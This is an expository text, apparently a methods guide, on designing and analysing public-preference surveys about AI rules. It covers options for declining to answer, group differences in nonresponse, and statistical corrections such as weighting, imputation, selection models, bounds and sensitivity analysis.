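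Awad and colleagues' stronger objection was to the wording. The first two options in Bigman and Gray's question mentioned killing and the third did not. The third could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this and run a second study, with 843 US participants, in which the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But as Awad and colleagues noted, the share choosing it fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. The wording may not explain all of that drop, because the second study also used a different online panel and had no British participants.

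In a third study, 89.9% of 993 participants preferred a car that ignored personal features to one that took them into account. But the second car used age, gender and status together, so neither option matched the view of a person who wanted priority only for children.

The reply also contained new data from the Moral Machine website. After their 13 decisions, users could open a page with a slider for each factor. The age slider, for example, ran from a baby to an elderly person, and its midpoint meant treating them equally. Awad and colleagues analysed the sliders of 585,531 users. Most users leaned clearly towards sparing humans, larger groups, the young and people who crossed legally. For gender, fitness, swerving, and whether to spare passengers or pedestrians, the most common position was equal treatment. Decisions in the scenarios had also shown only weak preferences on these four factors.

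The two methods gave clearly different results only for social status. In the scenarios, users tended to save people of higher status, but on the sliders they mostly chose equality. Awad and colleagues thought the scenario choices might reflect implicit bias, which users would probably not want a car to act on.

These data are less independent of the scenarios than they look, because each slider started at an estimate of that user's preference, calculated from their earlier decisions. A user who left the age slider alone counted as confirming the estimate. Awad and colleagues found similar results when they analysed only the sliders that people had moved, but even those people may not have moved them far. The page also invited users to help explain their decisions, which may have encouraged them to stay consistent. The sliders are therefore weak evidence that people really want to favour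 the young. The result on status is more convincing, because users had to move away from the starting estimate to produce it.

#### What "equal" means

The two teams largely agree about gender, fitness and status, but age is harder. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) suggest that the answer depends on what "equal" means. They argue that most people who ask for equality want *impartiality*, meaning that the victims' personal characteristics should not influence the decision. Impartiality rules out certain reasons, but it doesn't determine what the car should do when either a man or a woman will die, so an engineer also needs a decision rule.

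Several rules are impartial. The car could choose at random, alternate between the two kinds of victim, or always stay on course. If it stays on course and kills a woman who happened to be in the way, her gender played no part, but she and the man didn't have an equal chance of survival.

Paulo and colleagues gave 102 people nine dilemmas, each with one of these rules as the third option. Participants chose the impartial option 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant a random choice and 61% when it meant alternating. Some may have chosen to stay on course because they dislike the idea of a car swerving into someone, so support for impartiality itself is probably lower than 76%.

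| Study | Third option | Chose it for gender | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigman and Gray, first study | Treat the lives equally | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Bigman and Gray, second study | Decide without considering personal features | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Paulo and colleagues | Stay on course, choose at random or alternate | 89.5% | 41.2% |

Fewer people chose the option when it described more precisely what the car would do. Support for ignoring gender remained overwhelming, but support for ignoring age fell below half, and the remaining participants in the last study all wanted to save the young person. The samples and formats differ too much to attribute the whole decline to precision. Still, a developer who wants a rule that engineers can implement should describe that rule in the question, because some people who choose "treat equally" would reject every specific way of doing it.

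However it is worded, "treat equally" is a substantive answer, and analysts should not code it as "don't know". If an analyst dropped these answers as undecided from Bigman and Gray's first study, the result on gender would depend on about 26 of the 1,223 people. The form also needs a separate "don't know" option. None of these studies had one, so some people with no view may have chosen equality because it sounded safest.

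### Letting people abstain from a vote

In the studies so far, people gave opinions at no cost to themselves. Economists have tested letting people decline in surveys where each option has a price. In 1993 a panel set up by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration recommended that contingent valuation surveys ask people how they would vote on a programme, given its cost, and let them say that they would not vote.

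Carson, Hanemann and colleagues, including Krosnick and Presser, tested an explicit option not to vote in *Referendum Design and Contingent Valuation* (1998). Their questionnaire was about the Exxon Valdez, the tanker that spilled oil off Alaska. Interviewers described a programme to prevent another large spill and said it would cost the household a one-off tax of $10, $30, $60 or $120, chosen at random. They asked 300 people whether they would vote for or against it, and asked another 322 the same question with "or would you not vote" added. The share who chose neither for nor against, including people who said they weren't sure, was 6.7% in the first group and 17.7% in the second.

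Carson and colleagues counted every non-answer as a vote against the programme. They therefore expected that offering an option not to vote would lower support, whether the extra non-voters were indifferent, resembled the other voters, or opposed the programme but were embarrassed to say so. But support was 53% without the option and 52% with it, and the estimate of what the median household would pay fell only from $46.03 to $45.54. They concluded that most people who chose not to vote would have voted against the programme if they hadn't had the option.

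The study was too small to establish this firmly. The method used for the courts question suggests that about 7% of the extra non-voters would have supported the programme, but the margin of error runs from zero to more than three quarters. Carson and colleagues also found that non-voters and opponents had similar characteristics, but only 30 people had chosen "would not vote".

How the researchers counted non-answers made a larger difference than whether people had the option to decline. In the version with that option, a cautious estimate of the average payment was $54.01 when the researchers counted non-answers as votes against and 24% higher, at $66.97, when they dropped them.

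Carson and colleagues suggest that their floaters differed from those in ordinary opinion surveys because interviewers had spent about 20 minutes explaining the programme and, just before the vote, gave several reasons to oppose it. People who still voted for it were probably sure enough not to decline if given the option. A developer could likewise explain a proposed AI rule and its drawbacks before asking for a vote. Counting non-answers as opposition is harder to apply to AI. It makes sense for a new tax, since the cautious course is not to impose it, but a question about whether a chatbot should be blunt or gentle has no such default.

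### Choosing a format

When the reason for declining could change the decision, the form should offer separate options for "no opinion", "both acceptable", "neither acceptable" and "prefer not to say". Suppose 100 people choose between a blunt and a gentle chatbot. Thirty choose the blunt one, 25 choose the gentle one, 25 answer "both acceptable", 10 "no opinion", 8 "neither acceptable" and 2 "prefer not to say". With a single "don't know" button, the developer might have counted 45 people as undecided. With separate options, the developer can see that at least 55 people accept the blunt version, at least 50 accept the gentle one, and 8 object to both.

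This format suits public consultations and surveys with few questions. It is a poor fit for annotators who compare hundreds of responses, since six options take longer to read and give a hurried person more ways to avoid thinking. "Prefer not to say" belongs mainly on sensitive questions. SCRIPT, a Luxembourg education agency, advises that "no opinion" is often a better label than "don't know", because some people would rather guess than admit they don't know. It also recommends making clear that such options are not part of the rating scale. But "no opinion" would be the wrong label if the developer wants to find people who need more information.

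A forced choice followed by a certainty rating works better when the developer needs a preference for every item, as in reward model training, and when people can judge the items from the information given. The developer can then keep weak preferences in the data but give them less weight. Suppose 60 annotators prefer response A and 40 prefer B, but only 20 of those who prefer A are sure, compared with 30 of those who prefer B. Without the ratings, the developer would see that A has the majority but miss that most of the annotators who are sure prefer B.

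Certainty ratings don't identify everyone who would have declined. In Elkjær and Wlezien's survey, 79% of people who took a side on the estate tax said they were fairly or extremely sure, although 38.5% of those who could answer "don't know" did. Ratings also don't record objections to the choice itself. Someone can be certain that the car should save the woman if it must choose, and equally certain that it should not choose by gender. Forced choice is therefore a bad basis for a rule when a third course of action is available in practice. An annotator's ratings also add no information if they are the same on every item.

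If the developer doesn't know whether the format will affect the result, they can randomly assign people to different versions, as Schuman and Presser did. This is the only one of the three approaches that measures the effect of the form, and it also lets the developer estimate how the floaters would have answered. It suits pilot studies and large surveys on consequential questions. However, splitting the sample makes the results less precise. If 1,000 people answer one form, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 points, but if they are split evenly between two forms, the difference between the forms has a margin of about 6 points. That is small enough to detect an effect like the one in the Moral Machine dispute, but not the average shift of one point that Elkjær and Wlezien found.

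## Checking who declines and why

Even with a well-designed form, some people will give more non-answers than others. If one group declines more often than another, its views count for less in any result that uses only the answers given. A developer should therefore check who declined before deciding how to count non-answers.

### Measured differences

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides some of the most detailed recent figures on AI. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online for the study, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. They could also choose "cannot assess" or leave an item blank.

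About 12% rated none of the six uses. Few people left everything blank (1.3% to 2.9%, depending on the country), but 28.5% of French participants said they could not assess any of the uses, compared with 7.2% of Taiwanese and 6.6% of Chinese participants. Women, older people and people with less education were more likely to rate none, even after the researchers accounted for the other factors. People who opposed lethal autonomous weapons on principle or saw fewer benefits in AI were also more likely to rate none. Dropping the non-answers would therefore remove a larger share of those weapons' opponents than of everyone else.

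The gaps between countries also depend heavily on the question. The table shows the percentage of people in four of the countries who gave no rating, calculated from the number who answered each item.

| Country | Machines should never decide about life and death without human control | AI will bring major economic growth to the country | An AI system destroys enemy units without human intervention |
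|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7.2% | 17.8% | 22.1% |
| Finland | 4.2% | 12.6% | 15.4% |
| Taiwan | 5.0% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| China | 4.7% | 6.2% | 9.7% |

The shares of American and Chinese respondents who gave no answer differ by 2.5 points on the moral principle and 12.4 points on the weapon. Only 72 Americans gave no answer on the principle, so at least 149 of the 221 who didn't rate the weapon did answer the question about the principle. A developer who asked only about the weapon would have recorded these people as having no view.

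Value questions that don't mention AI can also produce gaps this large. In the European Social Survey, 1.3% of Danes and 17.1% of Bulgarians gave no answer to a question about the fairness of top incomes, according to *A Latent Variable Framework for Multiple Imputation with Non-ignorable Missingness* (2025).

The gender gap is smaller but very consistent. *What women "don't know"*, from the US magazine The Argument, covers 98 questions from the magazine's own polls, all with a "don't know" option. Women chose that option more often than men on 90 of them, including one about AI's impact on society. The average gap was under five percentage points.

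Age differences are less consistent across surveys. Pew Research Center ran experiments in the US and Australia in which half the participants could say they had never heard of a foreign leader. Women and people without a degree were again among the most likely to choose that option, but so were the youngest participants. In Jungherr and colleagues' survey, older people declined more. A developer can't assume that the age group that declines more on one topic will also decline more on another.

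### Knowledge and willingness to guess

Most research on the gender gap concerns factual quizzes about politics. *Using surveys to assess students' political knowledge* explains that researchers often count "don't know" as a wrong answer, on the untested assumption that both show a lack of knowledge. This scoring rewards guessing. Suppose a man and a woman each know the answers to 12 of 24 questions, and every question has three options. If he guesses on the other 12 and she answers "don't know", he will get about 4 more right and score about 16, while she will score 12.

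In 2004 the political scientists Jeffery Mondak and Mary Anderson examined whether this explained why men score higher on such quizzes in the US. About half of the gap disappeared once they removed the effect of "don't know" answers. Mary-Kate Lizotte and Andrew Sidman later analyzed 12 national surveys with a statistical model that estimates how often people guess. The Argument reports that they found women said "don't know" about 1.5 times as often as men, and that correcting for guessing reduced the knowledge gap by 36%.

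A 2015 experiment, described on a London School of Economics (LSE) blog, gave half of 804 Ohio voters a "don't know" option. Women scored significantly lower than men only among voters who had the option, and even then not in every subject area.

A question about values has no correct answer, so people can't raise their score by guessing, but their guesses are still counted. If men with no opinion tend to pick a side and women with no opinion tend to say "don't know", men's guesses will affect the result more than women's. There is some evidence that the gap extends to questions of judgment. Hansen and Goenaga's *Gender, Political Resources, and Expressions of Democratic Evaluations* cites earlier studies in which women were more likely than men to say "don't know" when asked about the state of democracy in their country.

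The exceptions in The Argument's polls suggest that familiarity with a topic also matters. Women were less likely than men to say "don't know" on eight questions, six of which were at least loosely related to parenting, such as whether the law should require age checks for AI chatbots. (The other two were about voting intention and Donald Trump's performance as president.) The magazine attributes this to mothers spending more time with their children and so having firmer views on these topics. If that is right, a developer could find a gender gap in "don't know" answers about AI in general but none about children's use of it, within the same survey.

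### Modesty and the middle of the scale

Some differences between countries may come from norms about how strongly to express oneself. People who feel that a firm opinion would be presumptuous may decline to answer or choose a point near the middle of the scale.

The evidence on declining does not fit this idea well. *Impacts of cultural factors and mode of administration on item nonresponse* compared answers to political questions across European countries using Geert Hofstede's national culture scores. Non-answers were more common in individualistic countries, where one might expect people to speak up. They were less common in countries where people accept large differences in power, and in countries where people are uncomfortable with uncertainty. But France scores high on both these last two traits and still had the highest rate of "cannot assess" in Jungherr and colleagues' survey. National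 scores are too crude for a developer to use them to work out why a particular group declined.

One of Pew's experiments gives better evidence that middle answers and "don't know" can replace each other. When the form didn't offer "not sure", 47% of Australians rated Chinese universities as average compared with those of other wealthy nations, but 33% did when it was offered. If people in one country tend to express uncertainty with a middle answer and people in another with "don't know", the first country will have fewer non-answers even though its people are no surer.

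Something like this may have happened in the military survey. Chinese and Taiwanese participants rarely declined, and their average ratings varied less, with standard deviations of 0.90 and 1.02 compared with 1.43 in the US. However, their ratings clustered around 5.3 or 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, which is mild approval rather than the midpoint of 4. Unsure participants may have chosen a mildly positive number, or opinion in those countries may be less divided.

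The Argument tried replacing "don't know" with "neither agree nor disagree", and found that men and women chose it at nearly the same rate. The gender gap no longer shows in the results, but the underlying difference may remain, because some women who would have said "don't know" may now appear as neutral.

### Fear of the authorities

People may also decline because they worry about who will see their answer. Shen and Truex (2020), in *In Search of Self-Censorship*, looked for signs of this in the World Values Survey, which has interviewed people in about 100 countries. They reasoned that lack of knowledge should produce non-answers on all political questions, while fear should produce them mainly on sensitive ones. Their index for a country in a given year is

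self-censorship index = average non-answer rate on sensitive questions − average non-answer rate on neutral questions.

The three sensitive questions asked about confidence in the government, respect for human rights and how democratic the country was. The three neutral ones asked about trust in other people, satisfaction with life and confidence in television. If an average of 12% of respondents decline the sensitive questions and 4% decline the neutral ones, the index is 0.08.

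The average was 0.022 in authoritarian countries and 0.014 in full democracies, a difference of less than one percentage point. A few countries accounted for most of the difference. China had some of the highest scores in 2001, 2007 and 2012, while Singapore, Thailand and Zimbabwe had scores similar to those of democracies. Shen and Truex take the low scores as a reason to doubt that people in most authoritarian countries are hiding widespread hostility to the government.

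That conclusion is too optimistic, because frightened people can say they are satisfied, which is safer than saying "don't know". Suppose that 40 of 100 people dislike their government. Without fear, all 40 say so. With some fear, perhaps 20 of them say "don't know". With severe fear, even "don't know" may sound like criticism, so all 40 say they are satisfied and the non-answer rate falls back to zero. The index would then be the same in the freest country as in the most frightened one. In the World Values Survey sample from Uzbekistan, fewer than 2% gave no answer on confidence in the government, and fewer than 3% expressed a lack of confidence. The true share who lacked confidence was probably higher.

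Similarly, in Jungherr and colleagues' data, only 2.5% of Chinese participants declined to say how far they trusted China to behave responsibly in the world, compared with 3.5% who declined to rate the US and 4.9% who declined to rate Russia. Their average rating of China was 6.17 out of 7. These ratings may well be sincere, but the low non-answer rate is not evidence that they are.

The neutral questions also cause problems. Confidence in television is not a neutral subject where the state controls the broadcasters. People also find it easier to say how satisfied they are with life than how democratic their country is, so the index may partly measure how difficult the questions are. Difficulty may therefore explain part of Shen and Truex's finding that self-censorship in China was higher among women, older people, the less educated and people registered in rural areas. Women, older people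 and the less educated also declined more often in the nine-country survey on AI, where most of the countries are democracies.

Social pressure can have the same effect without any threat from the state. Tufts University's *Silent Identities* describes a question from the 1992 US National Election Study about government efforts to integrate schools. Over a third of people said "don't know", and most of the rest were in favour. Earlier researchers had concluded that many of those who said "don't know" opposed integration but feared that others would think badly of them. A question about whether a chatbot should treat all religions alike could easily draw similar non-answers.

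### Interviewers, forms and translation

Before looking for differences between people, a developer should check that everyone had the same chance to decline. Under the master questionnaire for the latest completed wave of the World Values Survey (2017 to 2021), interviewers should not read out "don't know" or "no answer", but should record them separately if people volunteer them. Shen and Truex found that in earlier waves local teams had apparently chosen their own options, and that only 127 of 240 national samples had both codes. A country whose form lacked a refusal code could not record any refusals.

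An interviewer's presence also affects how often people give non-answers, although studies seem to disagree about whether it raises or lowers the number. Pew notes that people skip questions much less often online than with an interviewer, yet the European comparison found fewer non-answers when an interviewer was present. In *A randomized trial of mailed questionnaires versus telephone interviews*, 2.7% of people on the telephone and 13.9% of those who got a paper form answered "don't know" to the statement "I am as healthy as anybody I know".

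These results are compatible if people choose "don't know" more often when they can see it as an option. The paper form showed it in the middle of the scale, where some people may have taken it for a neutral answer. Online participants in Pew's usual surveys see no such option and can decline only by moving to the next page without answering. A developer who interviews rural participants by telephone and lets urban participants use a website may therefore find a gap between the two groups that comes entirely from the difference in survey format.

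Translation can cause similar problems even when the layout is identical. *An icon for "pass"?* is an online discussion among developers and users of Polis, the voting platform in the chatbot consultation described earlier. In the opening post, a developer explains that the team wants to keep the pass button as a catch-all for its many uses. An icon that suggested only one use might discourage the others. A Dutch team then reported that it was struggling to find a word that covered all the meanings. In its test run, people were unsure about the third option and not inclined to use it.

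Several contributors preferred "skip", which they thought would be less ambiguous across languages. But "skip" describes moving on, and someone who is still torn after thinking hard about a statement may not see it as their answer. One contributor worried that an icon could imply that the statement would come back later. Another suggested showing several buttons in some languages, all of which Polis would record as zero. That would make the options clearer to participants, but the data wouldn't show which one they chose, and a form with three ways to decline may draw more non-answers than a form with one.

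The discussion gives no figures on how much pass rates differ between languages. Comparing countries can't isolate the effect of language, because countries differ in many other ways. A cleaner test would randomly assign bilingual participants to one language or the other and compare how often each group passes.

### What a gap between groups can show

Two groups that decline at different rates don't necessarily have different values. Suppose that 60% of each group would support a rule if everyone had to vote, but 10% of the first group and 40% of the second decline, regardless of their view. The first group then splits 54% for and 36% against, with 10% declining, and the second splits 36% for and 24% against, with 40% declining. Support among those who voted is 60% in both. The second group still needs attention because its higher rate of declining gives it less say in the total.

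Equal pass rates can be just as misleading, because groups can pass for different reasons. If 20% of each group pass on a statement about religion, one group may have found the wording unclear while the other objected to a company asking about religion at all.

Researchers face a related difficulty with ordinary answers. In *What Societies Are Polarized About*, Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026) compared political attitudes in 155 countries and described the assumption that a given answer means the same everywhere as their central limitation. They partly tested it by checking whether questions worked the same way across regions, and most of their conclusions held up. Someone who declines most of the questions gives very few substantive answers to compare in this way, so the developer has to find out what they meant by some other method.

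### A group audit

An audit should begin with a table of non-answer rates for every question and group, with "don't know", refusals and blanks in separate columns. The table should group respondents by age, gender, education, country, language and type of form. The developer should also count people who left before the first question or failed a screening question about familiarity with AI, since omitting them can hide a gap between groups.

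The next step is to separate general reluctance to answer from reluctance about particular topics. The table below gives an invented example. In each of three language versions, 500 people were asked a neutral question about a chatbot's use of humour and a sensitive one about whether the police should use AI to monitor protests.

| Language version | Declined neutral question | Declined sensitive question | Difference |
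|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 13% | 5 points |
| B | 18% | 24% | 6 points |
| C | 8% | 21% | 13 points |

People using version B declined more often than those using version A, by about the same amount on both questions. The likely causes are general ones, such as a "don't know" label that sounds more inviting in that language or a less confident group of participants. People using version C declined about as often as those using version A on the neutral question, but their rate was 8 points higher on the sensitive one, which suggests distrust, fear or an objection to the topic. The difference is unlikely to be chance, since the margin of error is at most about 6 points. The sensitive question has no single answer that everyone knows to be safe, at least in a country with open debate about policing. Where such an answer exists, as in Uzbekistan, the developer can learn little from a low rate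 of declining.

With more questions, a statistical model can make the same comparison while accounting for differences between individuals. If *p* is the probability that a given person declines a given question, a simple version is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = person + question + *b* × group + *c* × group × sensitive.

The person term measures how readily someone declines in general, and the question term measures how often people decline that question. "Group" is 1 for members of the group under study and 0 for the comparison group, and "sensitive" is 1 for sensitive questions. A positive *b* means the group declines more often in general, and a positive *c* means sensitive questions raise its odds of declining by a larger factor than they do for the comparison group. In the example, moving from the neutral to the sensitive question multiplies the odds of declining by about 1.7 in version A,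 1.4 in B and 3.1 in C. Compared with A, *c* is clearly positive for C but not for B.

The person term is needed because some people decline repeatedly. *Patterns of item nonresponse behaviour to survey questionnaires are systematic* examined 109 questions from UK Biobank, a large health study. On average, 0.16% of participants chose "prefer not to answer" on each question. If everyone had been equally likely to do so, about 16% would have chosen it at least once. Only 8.8% did, so the refusals must have been concentrated among fewer people, although part of the gap could arise if some participants saw fewer questions. Treating every refusal as independent would overstate the amount of evidence about a group.

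"Don't know" answers and refusals are also best modelled separately if there are enough of both. Piekut (2024) did this for a European survey question about household income, treating difficulty and sensitivity as distinct reasons for not answering. The developer should also keep the unadjusted rates. If older people decline more often only because they have less schooling, a model that includes schooling will show no age gap, but older people's views will still be missing from the result.

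A researcher needs interviews to check whether a translated option means what the developer intended, because neither the table nor the model can show this. Before the survey starts, the researcher has to ask perhaps ten people in each language to answer a few questions aloud and explain what they would mean by each way of declining. Translating the label back into English is not enough, because an accurate translation of "pass" can still sound rude or like giving up.

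Finally, the developer should decide before collecting data how large a gap in decline rates between groups will lead to further work. If two groups of 500 people each decline about 10% of the time, chance can easily produce a gap of almost 4 points, so 5 points is a workable trigger. With 100 people in each group, chance can produce a gap of 8 points, so the developer needs a larger sample or a higher trigger. An audit that makes 100 comparisons will turn up about five "significant" gaps by chance, so it makes sense to choose in advance the few questions and groups that matter most to the decision.

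When a gap passes the trigger, the follow-up should depend on which questions show it. If the gap is general, the developer can test a new label or add a short explanation for a random half of the group and see whether the gap narrows. If the gap appears only on sensitive questions, an explanation probably won't help. An independent organisation could ask those questions again without collecting names, and ask people who still decline why.

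## Measuring and correcting the effect of dropping non-answers

An audit shows who declined, but not how far the missing answers move the overall result. Suppose a developer asks 500 people in group A and 500 in group B whether a chatbot should follow a particular principle. In group A, 10% decline to answer, and 60% of the rest are in favour. In group B, 40% decline, and 38% of the rest are in favour.

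| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People asked | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Declined | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Answered | 450 | 300 | 750 |
| In favour | 270 | 114 | 384 |
| Against | 180 | 186 | 366 |

A developer who drops the 250 non-answers will report 51.2% support (384 of 750), a narrow majority. But group A is half of the people and gave 60% of the answers. Weighting the two groups equally gives (60% + 38%) / 2 = 49% support, just short of a majority. Neither figure includes the views of the 250 people who declined, so support among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 38.4% to 63.4%.

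### The bias formula

Let *m* be the share of people who don't answer, *R* the average among those who do, and *N* the average that the others would have given. On a yes-or-no question, these averages are simply the shares in favour. The average for everyone is (1 − *m*)*R* + *mN*. A developer who drops the non-answers reports *R* instead, so the error is

bias = *R* − [(1 − *m*)*R* + *mN*] = *m*(*R* − *N*).

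The bias is the share of people who don't answer (*m*) times the difference between the average among those who answer (*R*) and the average among those who don't (*N*). In the example, *m* is 0.25 and *R* is 51.2%. If the people who declined would have answered like the rest of their group, 30 of the 50 in group A and 76 of the 200 in group B would be in favour. *N* is then 42.4% (106 of 250), and the bias is 0.25 × (51.2 − 42.4) = 2.2 points, the difference between 51.2% and 49%.

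The bias vanishes if everyone answers, or if the people who decline have the same average view as the people who answer. The averages would match if both groups declined at the same rate and for reasons unrelated to their views. Each group would then have kept its proper weight, and dropping the non-answers would have given 49%. The averages can also match because differences cancel out, even when the groups decline at very different rates. If 49% of the people who declined in group B were in favour, instead of 38%, *N* would be 51.2% and the original figure would be exactly right.

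A high rate of non-answers therefore doesn't prove a large error. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) makes this point about the long fall in survey response rates, which has raised the potential for bias but not necessarily the bias itself. A low rate does limit the error, because the averages can't differ by more than 100 points. If 2% of people decline, dropping them can't move the result by more than 2 points.

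The formula depends on *N*, which is unknown. Each correction below either fills in a value for *N* or works without one.

### Weighting by group

To weight by group, the developer divides each group's share of the population by its share of the answers. Group A gets a weight of 50/60 = 0.83 and group B gets 50/40 = 1.25. Each answer counts by its group's weight, so group A contributes 225 supporters and group B contributes 142.5, which together make up 49% of the 750 answers.

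This is only correct if the answers are missing at random, which here means that within each group the people who declined hold the same views as the people who answered. Weighting fails, and can even make the result worse, when people decline for a reason the developer didn't record. Suppose that 60% of the people who declined in group B were in favour, perhaps because supporters in that group found the question embarrassing. True support would then be 53.4%. The unweighted figure of 51.2% is 2.2 points too low, but the weighted one is 4.4 points too low, because weighting gives extra influence to the people in group B who answered.

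Finer groups make the assumption more believable but the estimates less precise. If only 10 of 500 people in some group answered, each of them would have to represent 50 people. The available data also limit how fine the groups can be. Rodemann and colleagues note that developers often can't get data on the characteristics that matter most, for example because of privacy rules, and that age or sex may then seem more important than they are.

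In the example, the loss of precision is small. The weighted estimate has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so a survey of this size couldn't reliably distinguish 49% from 51.2%. With 100,000 people, the margin would be about 0.4 points, and the choice between the two figures would matter much more.

### Multiple imputation

Imputation means filling in the missing answers with predicted ones. Using the people who answered, the developer fits a model that predicts their answers from whatever else the survey recorded. The model then estimates the probability that each person who declined is in favour, and a random draw turns that probability into a yes or a no. In *multiple* imputation, the developer does this many times, calculates the result each time, and averages the results.

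If group is the only predictor, each person who declined has a 60% chance of being counted as a supporter in group A and a 38% chance in group B. One run might add 33 supporters in A and 70 in B, bringing total support to 48.7%. Another might add 28 and 84, bringing it to 49.6%. The average over many runs is 49%, the same as with weighting.

The repetition is needed to get the margin of error right. A developer who filled in each blank once and then analysed the data as usual would be treating 250 guesses as real answers. With *M* runs, the correct variance is

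total variance = *W* + (1 + 1/*M*)*B*,

where *W* is the average of the ordinary sampling variances and *B* is the variance of the result from one run to the next. *B* is large when the model has little idea what the missing answers were. (For this to work, each run also has to allow for uncertainty in the model itself, usually by drawing its parameters at random too.)

Unlike weighting, the model can use a person's other answers, which provide a good deal of information if someone declined on this principle but voted on 30 others. In *Analyzing Incomplete Political Science Data*, King, Honaker and colleagues (2001) write that statisticians agree multiple imputation is better than the methods political scientists were using, which often meant dropping anyone with a missing answer. They also write that it would normally be better than dropping and almost never worse.

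The *Note on listwise deletion versus multiple imputation* disputes the second claim. Both methods can be biased when answers are missing not at random, but in one such case dropping is safe and imputation may not be. This is when a developer studies how one thing explains another, and the missing answers are about the explanation, not the outcome. For example, suppose a developer asks whether religious people are more likely to support a principle, and very religious people tend not to say how religious they are. Dropping them leaves fewer very religious people in the data, but those who remain can still show how people like them feel about the principle. An imputation model would probably guess that the missing people are less religious than they are, which would distort the relationship.

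A developer who only wants the share in favour doesn't have this protection, because the missing answers are in the outcome itself. If people hide their opposition by not answering, the model is fitted only to those who did answer. It then fills in too many supporters, and the margin of error doesn't reveal the bias. Liu and Su (2015), writing about imputed vote choices, warn that imputation without any further check can add bias.

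### Selection models

A selection model tries to estimate how far the people who declined differ from the rest in ways the survey didn't record. The economist James Heckman developed the approach in the 1970s. It uses two equations, which for a yes-or-no question are

a person answers if *aZ* + *u* > 0,

a person is in favour if *bX* + *e* > 0.

*Z* and *X* stand for recorded characteristics such as age and education, and *a* and *b* for their effects. The terms *u* and *e* stand for everything unrecorded that affects, respectively, whether the person answers and what they think. The model estimates ρ, the correlation between *u* and *e*. If ρ is zero, the developer needs to account only for the recorded characteristics. If ρ is positive, the unrecorded factors that make people more likely to answer also make them more supportive, so the people who declined are less supportive than their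 recorded characteristics would predict.

The developer can estimate ρ without the missing answers by finding something that changes whether people answer but not what they think. Suppose the developer surveys another 500 people from group B and sends a random half of them a reminder. Without the reminder, 150 of 250 answer and 57 are in favour, the same 38% as before. With it, 190 of 250 answer and 65 are in favour. The reminder has brought in about 40 more people, of whom only about 8 (20%) are in favour. Reluctant people in group B therefore seem to be less supportive than willing ones, and ρ is positive.

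If all the people who declined in group B were like those 40, support across both groups would be 45.4%. But 60 of every 250 people still didn't answer after the reminder, and nobody has observed their views. The model extrapolates to them, normally by assuming that *u* and *e* follow a bell curve. Under that assumption, the most reluctant people are also the least supportive, so the model would put support among those 60 below 20%.

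The weak points are the extrapolation and the reminder. If the reminder mentions that the principle protects children, it may change people's opinions as well as their likelihood of responding, which would make the estimate of ρ wrong. Often there is no reminder or similar intervention, and the researcher has to use a characteristic of the people surveyed, such as how hard they were to contact. Without either kind of variable, the software will still produce an estimate, but that estimate will depend almost entirely on the assumed bell curve, which the data can't confirm.

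### Bounds

The econometrician Charles Manski is known for the opposite approach of assuming nothing about the missing answers and reporting the full range of possible results. The developer counts all non-answers as opposition to get the lowest possible support, and all of them as support to get the highest. In the example, the range is from 384/1,000 = 38.4% to (384 + 250)/1,000 = 63.4%. Its width always equals the share of non-answers.

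Goetghebeur, Molenberghs and Kenward illustrate the method in *Sense and sensitivity when intended data are missing* with HIV tests of 787 pregnant women in Kenya. Of these women, 52 tested positive, 699 tested negative and 36 had unknown results. The share who were positive is therefore between 52/787 = 6.6% and 88/787 = 11.2%. They call this range the interval of *ignorance*, to distinguish it from *imprecision*, the ordinary sampling error from testing only some women.

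To allow for both, they take the lower end of the margin of error around the lowest result and the upper end of the margin around the highest. In the two-group example, this widens the range to 35.4–66.4%. With 100,000 people it would shrink to 38.1–63.7%, but adding more participants could never make it narrower than the original bounds.

Whether a range of 25 points is useful depends on the decision. If the developer adopts a principle only when two thirds of people support it, this one fails whatever the 250 people think, so there is no need to model their views. If the threshold is half, the principle could pass or fail within the bounds.

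Mild assumptions can narrow the range of possible results. A developer might be confident that the people who declined in each group are no more supportive than the people who answered, say because opposition to this principle is the embarrassing view. The highest possible result is then 49%, so there is no majority. This assumption is weaker than the one weighting requires, since it only fixes the direction of the difference. But if support was the embarrassing view, the developer would be just as confident in a wrong answer.

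### Sensitivity analysis

Between a single estimate and a 25-point range, the developer can ask how different the people who declined would have to be for the conclusion to change. With *N* again standing for the share of them in favour, support among everyone is

support = 38.4% + 0.25 × *N*.

Support reaches 50% when *N* is 46.4%, or 116 of the 250 people. Weighting by group gave an estimate of 106, so the conclusion that there is no majority depends on the views of about ten people out of 1,000.

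It is easier to judge whether a figure is plausible if it compares people who declined with others in their own group. The table assumes this difference is the same in both groups.

| People who declined, compared with answerers in their own group | Support among everyone |
|---|---|
| 20 points less favourable | 44% |
| 10 points less favourable | 46.5% |
| Equally favourable | 49% |
| 4 points more favourable | 50% |
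| 10 points more favourable | 51.5% |
| 20 points more favourable | 54% |

There is a majority only if the people who declined are more than 4 points more favourable than those who answered. The 750 answers can't show whether they are, so those answers alone can't establish a majority or rule one out.

Goetghebeur and colleagues suggest another way to set up the analysis, which some people will find more natural. They vary the ratio between the answering rates of people with different true answers. Call this ratio λ, and let it be the answering rate among opponents divided by the rate among supporters. Then

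odds of support among everyone = λ × odds of support among answerers.

When λ is 1, opponents and supporters are equally willing to answer, and the figure from dropping non-answers is correct. In the example, the odds among answerers are 384 to 366, so the majority disappears when λ falls to 366/384, or about 0.95, as it would if 76.8% of supporters and 73.2% of opponents had answered. Most developers would have trouble noticing a difference that small or ruling it out.

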